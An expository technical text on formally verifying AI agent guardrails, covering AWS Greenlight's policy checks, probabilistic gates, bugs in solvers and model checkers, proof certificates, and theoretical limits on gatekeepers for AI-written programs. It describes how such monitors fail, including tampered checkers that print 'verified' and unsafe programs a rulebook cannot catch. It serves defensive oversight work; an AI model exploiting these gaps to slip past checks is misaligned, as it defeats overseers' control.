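*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Greenlight, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that uses this kind of analysis. The service was still in preview in early December 2026. Greenlight denies access to every tool and network destination by default, and a team decides which connections to open. A language model drafts the rules from documents the team selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning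 then checks for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the new rule would have blocked.

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send e-mail can leak the records. The analysis also looks for such combinations, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. The analyst Frank Dickson, in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), adds that the solver works through every order in which the agent could call its tools, and that a rule can depend on what has already happened in a task. "No refund before an identity check" is one such rule.

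The rules are enforced outside the agent's program, either by Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which the agent's tool calls pass through, or by an open-source sandbox called Strands Box. Pogorelec reports that the agent therefore can't change or bypass the rules. As with the refund gate, this protects only against actions that go through the gateway.

Dickson praises AWS's documentation for listing the assumptions behind each kind of result, down to how the analysis rounds numbers. CBINEWS reports several of them:

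- The analysis assumes that tools report correctly what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the refund that follows still complies with the rule.
- Greenlight doesn't know who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies that information.
- A rule for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling.
- The check of an agent's permissions covers the runtime and gateway that the team names. It doesn't establish that the agent can't reach some other gateway.

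The documentation also lists checks that can end without a definite answer. When a result reads "verified, provided that ...", Dickson recommends treating the conditions as things the team still has to confirm. New rules should at first only log what they would have blocked, and a person should stay involved in any irreversible action.

The solver can find contradictions in the drafted rules, but it can't check whether the language model translated the company's documents into rules correctly. Dickson considers this translation the harder problem, because at many companies part of the real policy is unwritten and only long-serving employees know it.

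### Rules with uncertain conditions

All the conditions so far were definitely true or false. But a rule such as "send no confidential information to an outside service" may depend on a detector that can only estimate the probability that a message is confidential. The obvious solution is to set a threshold, such as treating a message as confidential if the detector gives it a probability of at least 0.5.

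*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how checking each message against a threshold can fail when an agent draws on several messages. In the paper's example, the detector gives one message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and another 0.25. Both are below the threshold, so the gate lets the agent send a text based on the two. But sending the text breaks the rule if either message is confidential, and the probability of that can be above the threshold.

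The exact figure depends on how the two cases are related. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both messages are confidential. The probability that at least one is confidential is then

0.45 + 0.25 − p₁₁

If the two are independent, p₁₁ = 0.45 × 0.25, and the result is about 0.59. If they are never both confidential, p₁₁ = 0 and the result is 0.70. If the second is confidential only when the first is, p₁₁ = 0.25 and the result is 0.45. The detector's two numbers don't determine which of these is right. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use the highest possible value, 0.70, and compare it with a single limit for the whole run. With a limit of 0.5, the gate blocks the message.

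With more uncertain facts, finding the worst case becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, with one variable for each combination of true and false. There are 2ⁿ combinations for n facts, or more than a billion for 30, so solving the program takes too long for a gate that has to run before each action. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller problem that considers the facts only singly and in pairs. They prove that the result is never below the true worst case, so if that result is within the limit, the real risk is too. However, the gate sometimes blocks an action that an exact calculation would have allowed.

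This calculation happens while the agent is running, unlike the checks of Tether's rules. It bounds the risk of the current run, given what the agent has done so far, but doesn't establish anything in advance about all runs.

The bound also needs reliable input probabilities. Engineers can test a fallible tool, such as a program that removes names from documents, on cases with known answers and calculate an upper limit for its error rate. If the tool makes no errors in N independent tests, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 1% for 300 tests. If an agent then uses the tool ten times in a run, the probability of at least one error is at most about 10%, whether or not the errors are independent.

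These figures hold only if the test cases resemble the real ones and nobody can influence when the tool fails. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume the second condition, and suggest that this is reasonable if the tool's input comes only from trusted sources or its developers have made it robust against the changes an attacker could make. An agent that reads e-mail from strangers takes input from untrusted sources, so its developers would have to show that the detector is robust before relying on the bound.

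## How far the checker itself can be trusted

A pass is the output of a program. The search of the refund gate ended with an empty stack, Storm compared a probability with a limit, and Z3 returned "unsatisfiable". Each result is right only if the program works correctly and its settings let it complete the check, so a different version or option might give a different verdict.

### Soundness and completeness

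A checker is sound if the property holds in the model whenever the checker returns "holds". It is complete if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. Neither is enough alone, since a program that always returns "violated" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound checker can report that a dangerous policy is safe, whereas an incomplete one raises false alarms or leaves questions open.

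People who build testing tools use "soundness" differently. *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023) distinguishes the soundness of proofs from the soundness of bug reports, which means that every reported bug is real. Google promises this second kind of soundness for its CEL verifier.

*Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) describes a test of Boogie, a program verifier, on three million small generated programs. Boogie never passed an incorrect program, but it rejected about 20% of the correct ones. This is weak evidence of soundness because only unusual formulas trigger the known bugs in the solver Boogie relies on, and random programs rarely produce such formulas.

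### Bugs in checkers and solvers

A sound algorithm can have an unsound implementation. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build formally verified proof checkers, then compared existing tools with these and other references. The comparison exposed soundness defects in five solvers and in three programs that check solvers' proofs.

One of the solvers was Z3, which Google's verifier and OpenShell both use. Philipp gave it a formula describing a set B such that B contains 0, B has no members outside {0, 1, 2, 3}, and B ∪ B has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" with its default settings in every version Philipp tried. If the formula had described a forbidden request that a policy allows, the checker would have wrongly passed the policy.

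Earlier studies found similar problems in other tools:

- *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) reports soundness or precision problems in four of six mature analyzers.
- *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes fuzzing, which means running a tool on large numbers of generated inputs. It led to fifty bug fixes in the C analyzer Frama-C, and it exposed soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip designers rely on for final approval of a design.

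None of these studies measures how often a pass is wrong in ordinary use. The Z3 defect is triggered only by formulas about finite sets, a fairly new feature that Philipp's own Z3 queries never use. A policy check that uses only numbers and simple comparisons is more reliable than one that uses rare features, but a count of known bugs can't establish that it is reliable.

### States that share a fingerprint

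Some checkers accept a small risk of error to save memory. One is TLC, a model checker for Leslie Lamport's specification language TLA+. Yu, Manolios and Lamport explain in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (1999) that TLC stores full states only while they wait in a queue to be examined. To detect repeated states, it keeps a 64-bit number, called a fingerprint, for each state it has reached. A billion fingerprints take 8 GB, however large the states are.

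When TLC generates a state, it first looks up the state's fingerprint. If the fingerprint is already stored, TLC treats the state as an old one and skips it without testing the invariant. But two different states can have the same fingerprint, which is called a collision. Suppose the refund gate lacks its guard on v, and (0,1) happens to have the same fingerprint as the initial state, (0,0). TLC would treat (0,1) as the initial state, skip it, and report that P1 holds.

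The probability of a collision follows from the same reasoning as the birthday problem. Among n distinct states there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with probability 1/2⁶⁴, so the probability of at least one collision is roughly

n² / 2⁶⁵

This risk is about 3 in 100 million for a million states and about 2.7% for a billion, because it grows with the square of the number of states.

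TLC prints its own estimate after a run. Kuppe (2019), in *Fingerprint collision probability*, gives the formula as

d × (g − d) / 2⁶⁴

where d is the number of distinct states and g the number of states TLC generated, including repeats. The difference g − d is thus the number of states that TLC skipped, and the formula gives each of them a chance of d/2⁶⁴ of having been a new state with a matching fingerprint. With a billion distinct states and three billion generated, TLC would print about 11%, four times the birthday estimate. The two agree when g is 1.5 times d. If g equals d, TLC skipped nothing, so no collision can have hidden a state, and the estimate is zero.

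Most models are small enough for the risk of a fingerprint collision to be negligible. In *Fingerprint Collision*, AmirHossein asked about a run for which TLC estimated the probability of a collision at 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Another user's run gave 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which Felipe (2025) called too remote to matter in his reply in *Fingerprint collision*. A collision doesn't always hide a violation, since the skipped state may be harmless. For large models, Kuppe suggests running TLC again with a different seed for the hash function, which changes all the fingerprints. If each run has an independent 2.7% risk of a collision, the risk that both have one is about 0.07%.

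### Value iteration that stops too early

Probabilistic checkers that use value iteration can stop too early. They stop once the values barely change, but the values may only be converging slowly.

Suppose an engineer models the robot's crossing of the icy yard in very short time steps. In each step the robot crashes with probability 0.0000004, reaches the goal with probability 0.0000096, and otherwise stays in the yard. The probability of ever crashing is 0.0000004/0.00001 = 0.04, four times the limit of 0.01. But the first round of value iteration gives an estimate of 0.0000004. If the checker stops once no value changes by more than 0.000001, it stops after that round and passes the policy based on an estimate that is 100,000 times too small.

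Comparing the change with the value works better, but is still not safe. With a relative tolerance of 0.000001, the iteration would run for about 240,000 rounds and stop at 0.036. That value is high enough to reject the policy here, but the same policy would wrongly pass a limit of 0.038.

Interval iteration solves this by adding a second sequence that approaches from above. It starts with 1 for every state except those from which a crash is impossible, which stay at 0, and applies the same sums. The true probability always lies between the two sequences. For the original "slow" action, with its 0.001 probability of a crash and 0.5 probability of staying in the yard, they develop as follows:

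| Round | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.5010 |
| 3 | 0.0018 | 0.1268 |
| 5 | 0.0019 | 0.0332 |
| 7 | 0.0020 | 0.0098 |

After seven rounds the upper value is below 0.01, so the policy passes even though the exact probability is still unknown. In the model with short time steps, the first interval runs from 0.0000004 to 0.99999, which is too wide to show whether the policy passes. After about 29,000 rounds the lower value exceeds 0.01, and the checker can report a violation.

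The method needs more care when no policy has been fixed and the checker is looking for the worst case. If some policy could loop forever, the upper value may stay at 1 for the states in that loop, so the checker has to merge those states first.

Rounding can still cause errors. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant digits, so a computer stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ as exactly 1, and a tiny chance of leaving a state is lost. A careful implementation rounds the lower values down and the upper values up. Exact fractions avoid the problem (the risk for "fast" is exactly 1/45), but they make large models much slower to solve.

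### Missing answers that look like passes

A checker can also time out, crash or return "unknown", and the script around it then has to turn this into a verdict. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) describes several ways this went wrong in its design tool for embedded systems. The tool decides which processor cores should run each safety function and its backups, using a constraint solver to find the cheapest design that meets the requirements. An interrupted installation once left a solver that crashed on every run and returned no solution, which looked as if no valid design existed. In a containment check, where "no solution" means that the rules allow no forbidden request, the same fault would look like a pass.

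Another of their scripts skipped timeouts without reporting them, which hid that none of the alternative solvers had produced an answer on one group of problems.

Philipp found similar faults. One test had the wrong file names, so it compared no files and found no differences. In another experiment, a deliberate change to a proof checker swapped the commands that end the program after acceptance and after rejection. The altered program still passed formal verification, but it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

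A script should therefore count a pass only when the checker finishes normally and explicitly reports one. It also helps to include a policy that must fail. For example, if the refund gate passes without its guard on v, something is wrong with the set-up.

### A second tool

Running a second checker can expose errors in the first. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) compared several checkers on two pieces of car software, and their verdicts contradicted each other 3 times on one and 18 times on the other. Each contradiction means at least one tool was wrong, but doesn't show which one. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two tools may share an error.

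SafeDSE uses a separate verifier, which shares no code with the constraint model, to recheck every design. To test the verifier, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki corrupted 421 valid designs so that each broke one requirement. The first version rejected only 191 because it took execution times, costs and other figures from the design it was checking. The current version recomputes these figures, rejects all 421, and still accepts all 4,113 valid designs stored from the experiments. It also calculates the system's timing in two unrelated ways, by analysing cycles in a graph and by simulation.

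The verifier and the constraint model still read the same input from the same front end, the program that translates the user's specification, so an error there affects both. For example, the front end once gave some checking components the execution time of a full backup copy, and some backup copies the time of a checking component. The verifier would have used the same wrong times. Two checkers for the refund gate would have the same problem if both read a model in which the translator had added a guard that the running code lacks.

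Philipp's checkers come in pairs for a similar reason, and the two in each pair use different compilers and proof tools. But AI models from a single family wrote both, so Philipp warns that both may have the same mistakes in their specifications and input-reading code.

### An invariant as a certificate

A certificate is evidence that the checker produces along with its verdict and that a simpler program can check. Even if the original checker is large and full of bugs, it will not produce a valid certificate for a wrong verdict.

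An inductive invariant, the kind of condition used in the proof of Tether's rules, can serve as a certificate for a safety property. The certificate checker repeats the two steps of the induction and confirms that no state satisfying the invariant violates the property.

For P2, "no second refund", let c be the observer's count of refunds, with 2 standing for "more than one". The condition c ≤ 1 is not an inductive invariant, because a permitted action can break it. The state with v = 1, r = 0 and c = 1 satisfies the condition, but the gate permits a refund there, which raises c to 2. The invariant has to be strengthened to exclude this state, which no run reaches.

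The invariant c = r works. There are 12 combinations of v, r and c, and four of them satisfy it:

| State (v, r, c) | Identity check leads to | Refund leads to |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (1,0,0) | refused |
| (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,1,1) |
| (0,1,1) | (1,1,1) | refused |
| (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | refused |

The initial state (0,0,0) is in the table, all five transitions lead to states in the table, and c is never 2, so P2 holds. The certificate checker only loops over the rows, so it needs no stack or record of visited states. The invariant may include unreachable states, such as (0,1,1). If someone removes the guard on r, a refund leads from (1,1,1) to (1,1,2), which is not in the table, so the certificate checker rejects the invariant.

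The same procedure catches errors caused by hash collisions. If the model checker's list of visited states is used as the invariant and a collision made the model checker skip a state, some transition leads from a listed state to one outside the list. To detect this, the certificate checker has to compare full states rather than fingerprints.

Bounds on probabilities can have certificates too. Substituting 0.01 into the right-hand side of the equation for "slow" can prove that the risk of a crash in the yard is at most 0.01. The result is 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.006, and since this is no higher than 0.01, the true risk is at most 0.01. For "fast" the result is 0.021, so the test fails. It also fails for the false value of 0.0000004 in the model with short time steps, because one more round almost doubles that value.

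### Proofs from solvers

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it can return values that anyone can check, but an answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a proof. Philipp gives a small example with four conditions that can't all be true: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". First, x must be true, because if it were false, the first condition would require y and the second would forbid it. Second, with x true, the third condition requires y and the fourth forbids it. The proof lists the conditions used in each step, so the program that checks it doesn't have to search.

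Philipp extended Z3 to write proofs of this general kind and applied it to 3,726 queries from a tool that verifies programs. The proof checkers accepted a proof for every query, and checking took about as long as the original verification. But the format covers only the kinds of formula that these queries needed. It doesn't cover text, so the containment check for `orders.*` would return "not certified".

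Programs that check proofs can also have bugs. One widely used program accepted a "proof" that was only a final step with no reasons given. *Keel* (2026) uses about 64 million altered certificates to compare two certificate checkers for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. The checker with a soundness proof never crashed, while the tests exposed five bugs in the other.

A valid proof can also be about the wrong problem. Philipp found a solver that ignored commands to discard earlier assumptions, so it correctly proved a contradiction in assumptions the user had already withdrawn. A certificate checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of accepting the solver's version.

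### An execution graph checked by Rocq

In *DeCompCert*, Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) used a certificate much like the refund gate's for a small C program. DeCompCert reconstructs C code from assembly code produced by CompCert, a verified compiler. Priya and colleagues proved that the assembly matches every well-defined behavior of the reconstructed C program. To show that the two behave identically, someone must also prove that the C program never does anything the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero.

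The certificate for a program that calculates a checksum was a graph of the program's possible executions, with 97 states and 130 edges. Rocq, a proof assistant with a small kernel that checks every proof, tested the graph, so nobody had to trust whatever produced it. The test covered the program's memory operations and every order in which C allows a computer to evaluate an expression. It also showed that the program can't get stuck and that every execution ends with the result 222. By the general theorem, the assembly code gives the same result.

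This proof covers one program that takes no outside input, and other programs need their own proofs. CompCert's interpreter ran 23 reconstructed programs that had passed tests when compiled, and 15 got stuck or reached undefined behavior.

### What remains in the trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be right. For the DeCompCert theorem, it includes Rocq's kernel, CompCert's definitions of what C and assembly programs do, and CompCert's assumptions. Anyone who starts from an assembly file must also trust the program that reads the file. The theorem does not cover the assembler and linker, which produce the final executable.

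Philipp's trusted base no longer includes the solvers, but it still includes compilers, the programs that read the input, the specifications, and the code that prints the verdict. In one attack, a change to that code made a proof checker print "verified" for a rejected proof whenever a particular environment variable was set.

A valid certificate does not rule out errors in translating the program into a formula. Verus, the program verifier in Philipp's experiments, has three known bugs in this translation, and each can make it accept a false statement. In such cases, Z3 correctly reports that the mistranslated formula is unsatisfiable, so the certificate is valid.

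For the refund gate, the trusted base would be the short program that checks the invariant, the compiler and computer it depends on, the translation of the gate's code into a model, and the decision to express "no second refund" as c ≤ 1.

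## From a finite check to a claim about every case

Even a correct verdict often covers fewer cases than its wording suggests. "The gate never pays an unchecked customer" may be a claim about one small model, arbitrarily long runs, any number of customers, or whatever policy the company installs next. Passing the check supports these claims to different degrees.

| Claim | When a pass covers it |
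|---|---|
| Every run of one finite model | Whenever the search finished |
| Runs of any length, after a search with a step limit | Only if longer runs can't reach anything new |
| Every size of a system, such as any number of customers | Only if larger sizes can't fail in new ways |
| Every policy | Only for policies limited to actions that the check already allowed for |

### Searches with a step limit

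The search of the refund gate ended when no unvisited state remained, so its pass covers runs of any length. For large models, engineers often use bounded model checking instead, which looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps. A solver treats a whole run as one formula, which *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) gives in this form for k steps:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

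Here, I is true of the initial states, T is true of two states if one step leads from the first to the second, and P is the property. If the solver finds states that satisfy the formula, they form a counterexample. If no states satisfy it, no run violates P at step k, and the checker moves on to k + 1.

A checker that stops too early can miss a violation. Without its guard on r, the refund gate violates P2, "no second refund", but the shortest violation takes three steps ("check, refund, refund"), so a search limited to two steps would miss it.

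A completeness threshold is a step limit within which any violation must show up. For an invariant in a finite model, the number of states minus one is always enough. A longer run must visit some state twice, and cutting out the loop between the two visits gives a shorter run to the same final state. The gate and its observer have 12 combinations of values, so 11 steps suffice. For a model with an enormous number of states, this threshold is too large to be useful.

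The number of steps actually needed is often much lower. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes a tool that adds a loop-free check, which uses the solver to determine whether any run can take k steps without repeating a state. If none can, longer runs can't reach new states. In the correct gate, the longest run without a repeated state is "check, refund", so a search to two steps covers every reachable state.

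Bounded checkers for program code make k copies of a loop's body. As *Kani* (2026) explains for a checker of Rust programs, the tool then adds an unwinding assertion, which tests whether the loop has ended after the last copy. If the assertion passes, no execution runs the loop more than k times, so the result covers every execution. *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs* (2026) gives the example of an encryption algorithm whose loops always run over 256 numbers. If the assertion fails, the result covers only executions that stay within k iterations.

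In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied 2,005 bounded checks from 24 open-source projects. Just over half set limits on loops, and the median of each check's largest limit was two. All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, and only two of the 1,948 checks that finished failed one, so even these low limits were mostly high enough for the inputs that the checks allowed. However, 63% of the checks restrict their inputs. If a check allows only lists of up to two items, two rounds of a loop may be enough, but the pass doesn't cover longer lists.

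### Induction over several steps

A gate that handles requests forever has no last round, so its unwinding assertion would fail at any limit. Induction avoids this problem, but one-step induction proves P2 only with the stronger condition c = r, which served as P2's certificate. Here c is the observer's count of refunds.

An alternative called k-induction keeps the original condition but looks further back. It has two parts:

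1. Check that the first k states of every run satisfy the property.
2. Check that no sequence of k different states that satisfy the property leads to a state that violates it.

For P2, k = 3 is enough. A second refund can only come from the state (v, r, c) = (1,0,1). The only other state that leads there is (0,0,1), through an identity check. No permitted action leads to (0,0,1), because every permitted action leaves v at 1. So no sequence of three different good states ends in a second refund, and P2 holds for runs of any length.

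Kani has a similar option. The programmer supplies an invariant for a loop, and the tool checks it by induction instead of copying the loop. Few people use such options. Kolyakov and colleagues found loop invariants in only three of the 24 projects they studied.

### From one customer to any number

The refund gate's two variables describe a single customer. Suppose the company extends the gate to N customers. The programmer gives each customer i a separate refund variable rᵢ, but keeps the single variable v for everyone's identity checks. A check of any customer sets v to 1, and the gate permits a refund to customer i if v = 1 and rᵢ = 0. The property is now P3: only a checked customer gets a refund.

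With one customer, the gate passes. With two customers, A and B, it fails in two steps:

1. The agent checks A's identity, which sets v to 1.
2. The agent requests a refund for B. Since v = 1 and B has had no refund, the gate permits it.

P1, "no refund before an identity check", still holds in this run because a check came first. But the gate doesn't record whose identity the agent checked. A search with only one customer can't find this fault, however long the runs, because the violation occurs only when a check on one customer allows a refund to another.

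Three customers might seem to allow yet another kind of failure, and so might a thousand. A deletion argument rules this out:

1. Take any run with N customers that violates P3, and stop at the first refund to an unchecked customer, B.
2. The gate permitted this refund, so v was 1. The agent must therefore have checked someone earlier. Call this customer A. Since nobody checked B, A and B are different people.
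3. Delete everything except one check of A and the refund to B.
4. The gate still permits what is left. It always permits checks, the check of A sets v to 1, and B has had no refund.

The shortened run involves only two customers, so any violation with N customers has a counterpart with two. A design that passes with two customers therefore can't fail with more.

The obvious repair is to give each customer i a separate variable vᵢ. Permission to refund B then depends only on B's own actions, so deleting the other customers' actions leaves a valid run, and adding one idle customer makes it a two-customer run. Any violation of P3 would therefore still appear with two customers. The repaired gate has nine reachable states with two customers, and P3 holds in all of them, so it holds for any number of customers. A direct search with 20 customers would have to visit 3²⁰ states, about 3.5 billion.

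Two is a cutoff for these gates. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) defines a cutoff as a number c such that a system of any size n ≥ c has the property exactly when the system of size c has it. The definition doesn't cover sizes below c, which is why the faulty gate could pass with one customer.

The deletion argument requires the gate to treat all customers alike. Suppose the programmer stores the checks in a table with 100 slots, and customer 101 shares a slot with customer 1. A check of customer 1 then permits a refund to customer 101. The gate passes with any number of customers up to 100 and fails with 101. Deleting the other 99 customers removes the fault, because customers in a two-customer system have separate slots.

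### Why no general method finds a cutoff

Apt and Kozen showed in 1986 that checking every size of a system is undecidable, which means that no program can always do it correctly. *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs* (2026) cites their paper for this general result. It rules out a program that computes a cutoff for every system and property.

Arguments of this kind rest on the halting problem. Suppose a program D could always determine whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program p and uses D to check whether p stops when given its own code as input. If D outputs "stops", G runs forever, and otherwise G stops. When G is given its own code, D's output about G is wrong either way, so D can't exist.

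No general method can check a property for systems of every size, because it would solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can build a system of N small processes, each storing one cell of M's memory. Together they can simulate M for as long as it needs at most N cells. The property to check is that the simulated program never stops. If M does stop, it has used only finitely many cells, so every large enough system violates the property. If M never stops, systems of every size satisfy it. An ordinary model checker can still handle any single size, given enough time and memory.

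*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) points out that a cutoff still exists for any given system and safety property. In families where a larger system can do everything a smaller one can, the cutoff is the smallest size that fails, or 1 if no size fails. The difficulty is finding it. The same paper describes a small process that can reach a certain state only in systems of at least 16 processes, so someone who checked every size up to 15 would wrongly conclude that the state was unreachable. In some families, the cutoff grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as the process gets larger.

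Several restricted classes have cutoffs that are known and small:

- In a ring of identical processes that pass a token around, Emerson and Namjoshi proved that a small cutoff exists and depends on the form of the property. But the token must carry no information. If it carries a single bit, the problem is undecidable, according to Baumeister, Eichler and colleagues (2024), in *Parameterized Verification of Round-based Distributed Algorithms via Extended Threshold Automata*.
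- For processes of equal priority that share resources, the cutoff is the number of resources plus the number of processes that the property mentions, as *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) reports. A property about two users of one printer therefore needs a check with three users.
- *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) gives a computable cutoff for certain programs that convert one software design model into another. The theorem excludes properties that require something to be absent or unique, so a rule like "at most one refund" would need a separate argument.

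### Voting protocols of any size

Threshold automata describe protocols in which many computers exchange messages and act once enough messages have arrived. They are well studied, and checkers need no cutoff for them because the checkers treat the number of computers as an unknown. *TACO* (Eichler, Baumeister and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tools for checking threshold automata.

In one example, a simple vote, each of n computers broadcasts 0 or 1 and decides on a value once it has at least n − t votes for that value. Here t is the maximum number of faulty computers the protocol should tolerate, and the designers assume n > 3t. The property to check is that no two computers decide on different values.

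Suppose two computers decided on different values. Each value would need at least n − t votes, or 2n − 2t altogether. Only n votes exist, so 2n − 2t ≤ n, which means n ≤ 2t. This contradicts n > 3t, so the property holds for every n. A solver can check this argument with n and t as unknown whole numbers. Without the assumption that n > 3t, it could return n = 2 and t = 1 as a counterexample, because a single vote is then enough for each decision.

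The problem is decidable as long as the shared counters only go up. It becomes undecidable if the protocol can lower or reset them, as protocols that run in rounds often do. For such protocols, Eichler and colleagues use algorithms that give a correct answer if they finish but may run forever.

In experiments by Baumeister and colleagues, whether a benchmark belonged to the decidable class mattered less than one might expect. At least one algorithm answered each of the 12 benchmarks with resets within the 20-minute limit, while four of the 31 benchmarks in the decidable class went unanswered. The researchers remark that an engineer gains nothing from an algorithm that is guaranteed to finish within a thousand years.

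### Every policy

A pass normally covers only the policy that the checker examined. But a pass for the refund gate covers every agent behind it, and a worst-case check of a Markov decision process covers every policy that chooses among its actions. Both cover more because the model already includes everything those agents or policies could do.

Model checking is harder to apply to AI agents that make up their own plans. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that when an agent creates its policy while running, nobody can check the policy in advance, so we have to verify the policy generator instead. If the agent writes programs, this means judging every program it might write.

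Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof is short for the property "never performs a forbidden action". Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation and then performs the forbidden action. The new program is safe exactly when M never stops, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem.

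### Two rulebooks

Rice's theorem leaves open whether a checker could at least confirm all the safe programs, or all the unsafe ones. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) answers this for a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has two finite rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate that a terminating program can check. The programs the gatekeeper reads have no limit on time or memory.

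| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret value is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A violation is easy to certify with the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden action, because anyone can check that number by running the program that far. Certifying every safe program is impossible, because a program can run another program M and perform the forbidden action if and only if M stops. A certificate that this program is safe would prove that M never stops. If every safe program had a certificate, running M while searching for one would solve the halting problem.

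It is harder to certify either that a program answers every request or that it doesn't. A thousand answered requests don't show that the next one will be answered, and if a request never gets an answer, the record at any point shows only that it hasn't been answered yet. More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that certificates can cover every program in a category defined by visible behavior exactly when membership can be established by a finite record from a list that a program can generate. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never acts" doesn't.

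The theorem doesn't conflict with the earlier proofs that the refund gate never pays twice and that Tether's policy never lets secret data leave. It rules out a fixed rulebook that covers every safe program, but many individual programs still have proofs. For others, nobody has found one. Pérez-Acle's example program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

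### A safe program that the rulebook misses

Every rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program also fails to certify some safe program of roughly the rulebook's own length, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. The program contains a copy of the rulebook's certificate checker and can refer to its own code. It searches for a certificate that it is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one.

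If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook would contain an error. So a rulebook without errors contains no such certificate, the search never ends, and the program never acts. The program is safe, but the rulebook can't be used to prove it. If the certificate checker is n bits long, the program's length is n bits plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program needed fewer than 950 characters beyond its checker, and none performed the forbidden action in 100,000 steps.

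The argument above proves that the missed program is safe, for anyone who accepts that the rulebook is free of mistakes. A second rulebook could include this argument, but the same construction would then produce another safe program that the second rulebook can't prove safe.

### Time limits and finite memory

Suppose the gatekeeper only has to determine whether a program performs the forbidden action within T steps. This is decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for T steps and check. The remaining question is whether the gatekeeper could find the answer faster by reading the code.

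Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can predict the first T steps of every program much faster than by running them. For any checker, there is a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before step T, the program has time to make that answer wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend time roughly proportional to T on this program, even though the length of the program's code grows only with the number of digits in T. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

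In a small experiment, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, with step limits from 8 to 1,024. The checker that ran the program for the full time was always right. The other seven, including one that ran it for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden action, were wrong at every limit.

Finite memory has the same effect as a time limit. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states. If it hasn't performed the forbidden action after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never perform that action. The halting problem therefore doesn't arise for finite models, and a model checker can in principle always reach a verdict. But for some programs, any checker that is always right needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps. With 64 bits, at a billion steps per second, this would take nearly 600 years.

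State explosion causes the same difficulty in ordinary model checking. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives an algorithm whose running time is also only proportional to the length of the formula, but the algorithm doesn't reduce the number of states. State explosion is less of a problem for a policy written out as a table, since the table is already about as long as the list of states it covers. It becomes a problem when a short program describes a huge number of states, or when combining the policy with the environment model multiplies the number of states.

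### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper rarely has to recognize every safe program. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs it must admit, O, from the larger set of all permitted programs, P. It then needs only a set A that lies between the two:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Suppose a set A contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and no forbidden program. If an algorithm can decide membership in A, the gatekeeper can admit every program it must, reject every forbidden one, and always give an answer. If certificates can only confirm membership, the gatekeeper can still admit every program it must and no forbidden one, but it may never give an answer for some programs outside A.

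For example, a company might only need its agent to run scripts that have no loops and make a fixed list of tool calls. A checker can recognize these scripts from their text and check that they contain no forbidden calls. It will reject many harmless scripts with loops, but the company doesn't need to run those. The Linux kernel's verifier for extension programs similarly rejects any program it can't prove safe.

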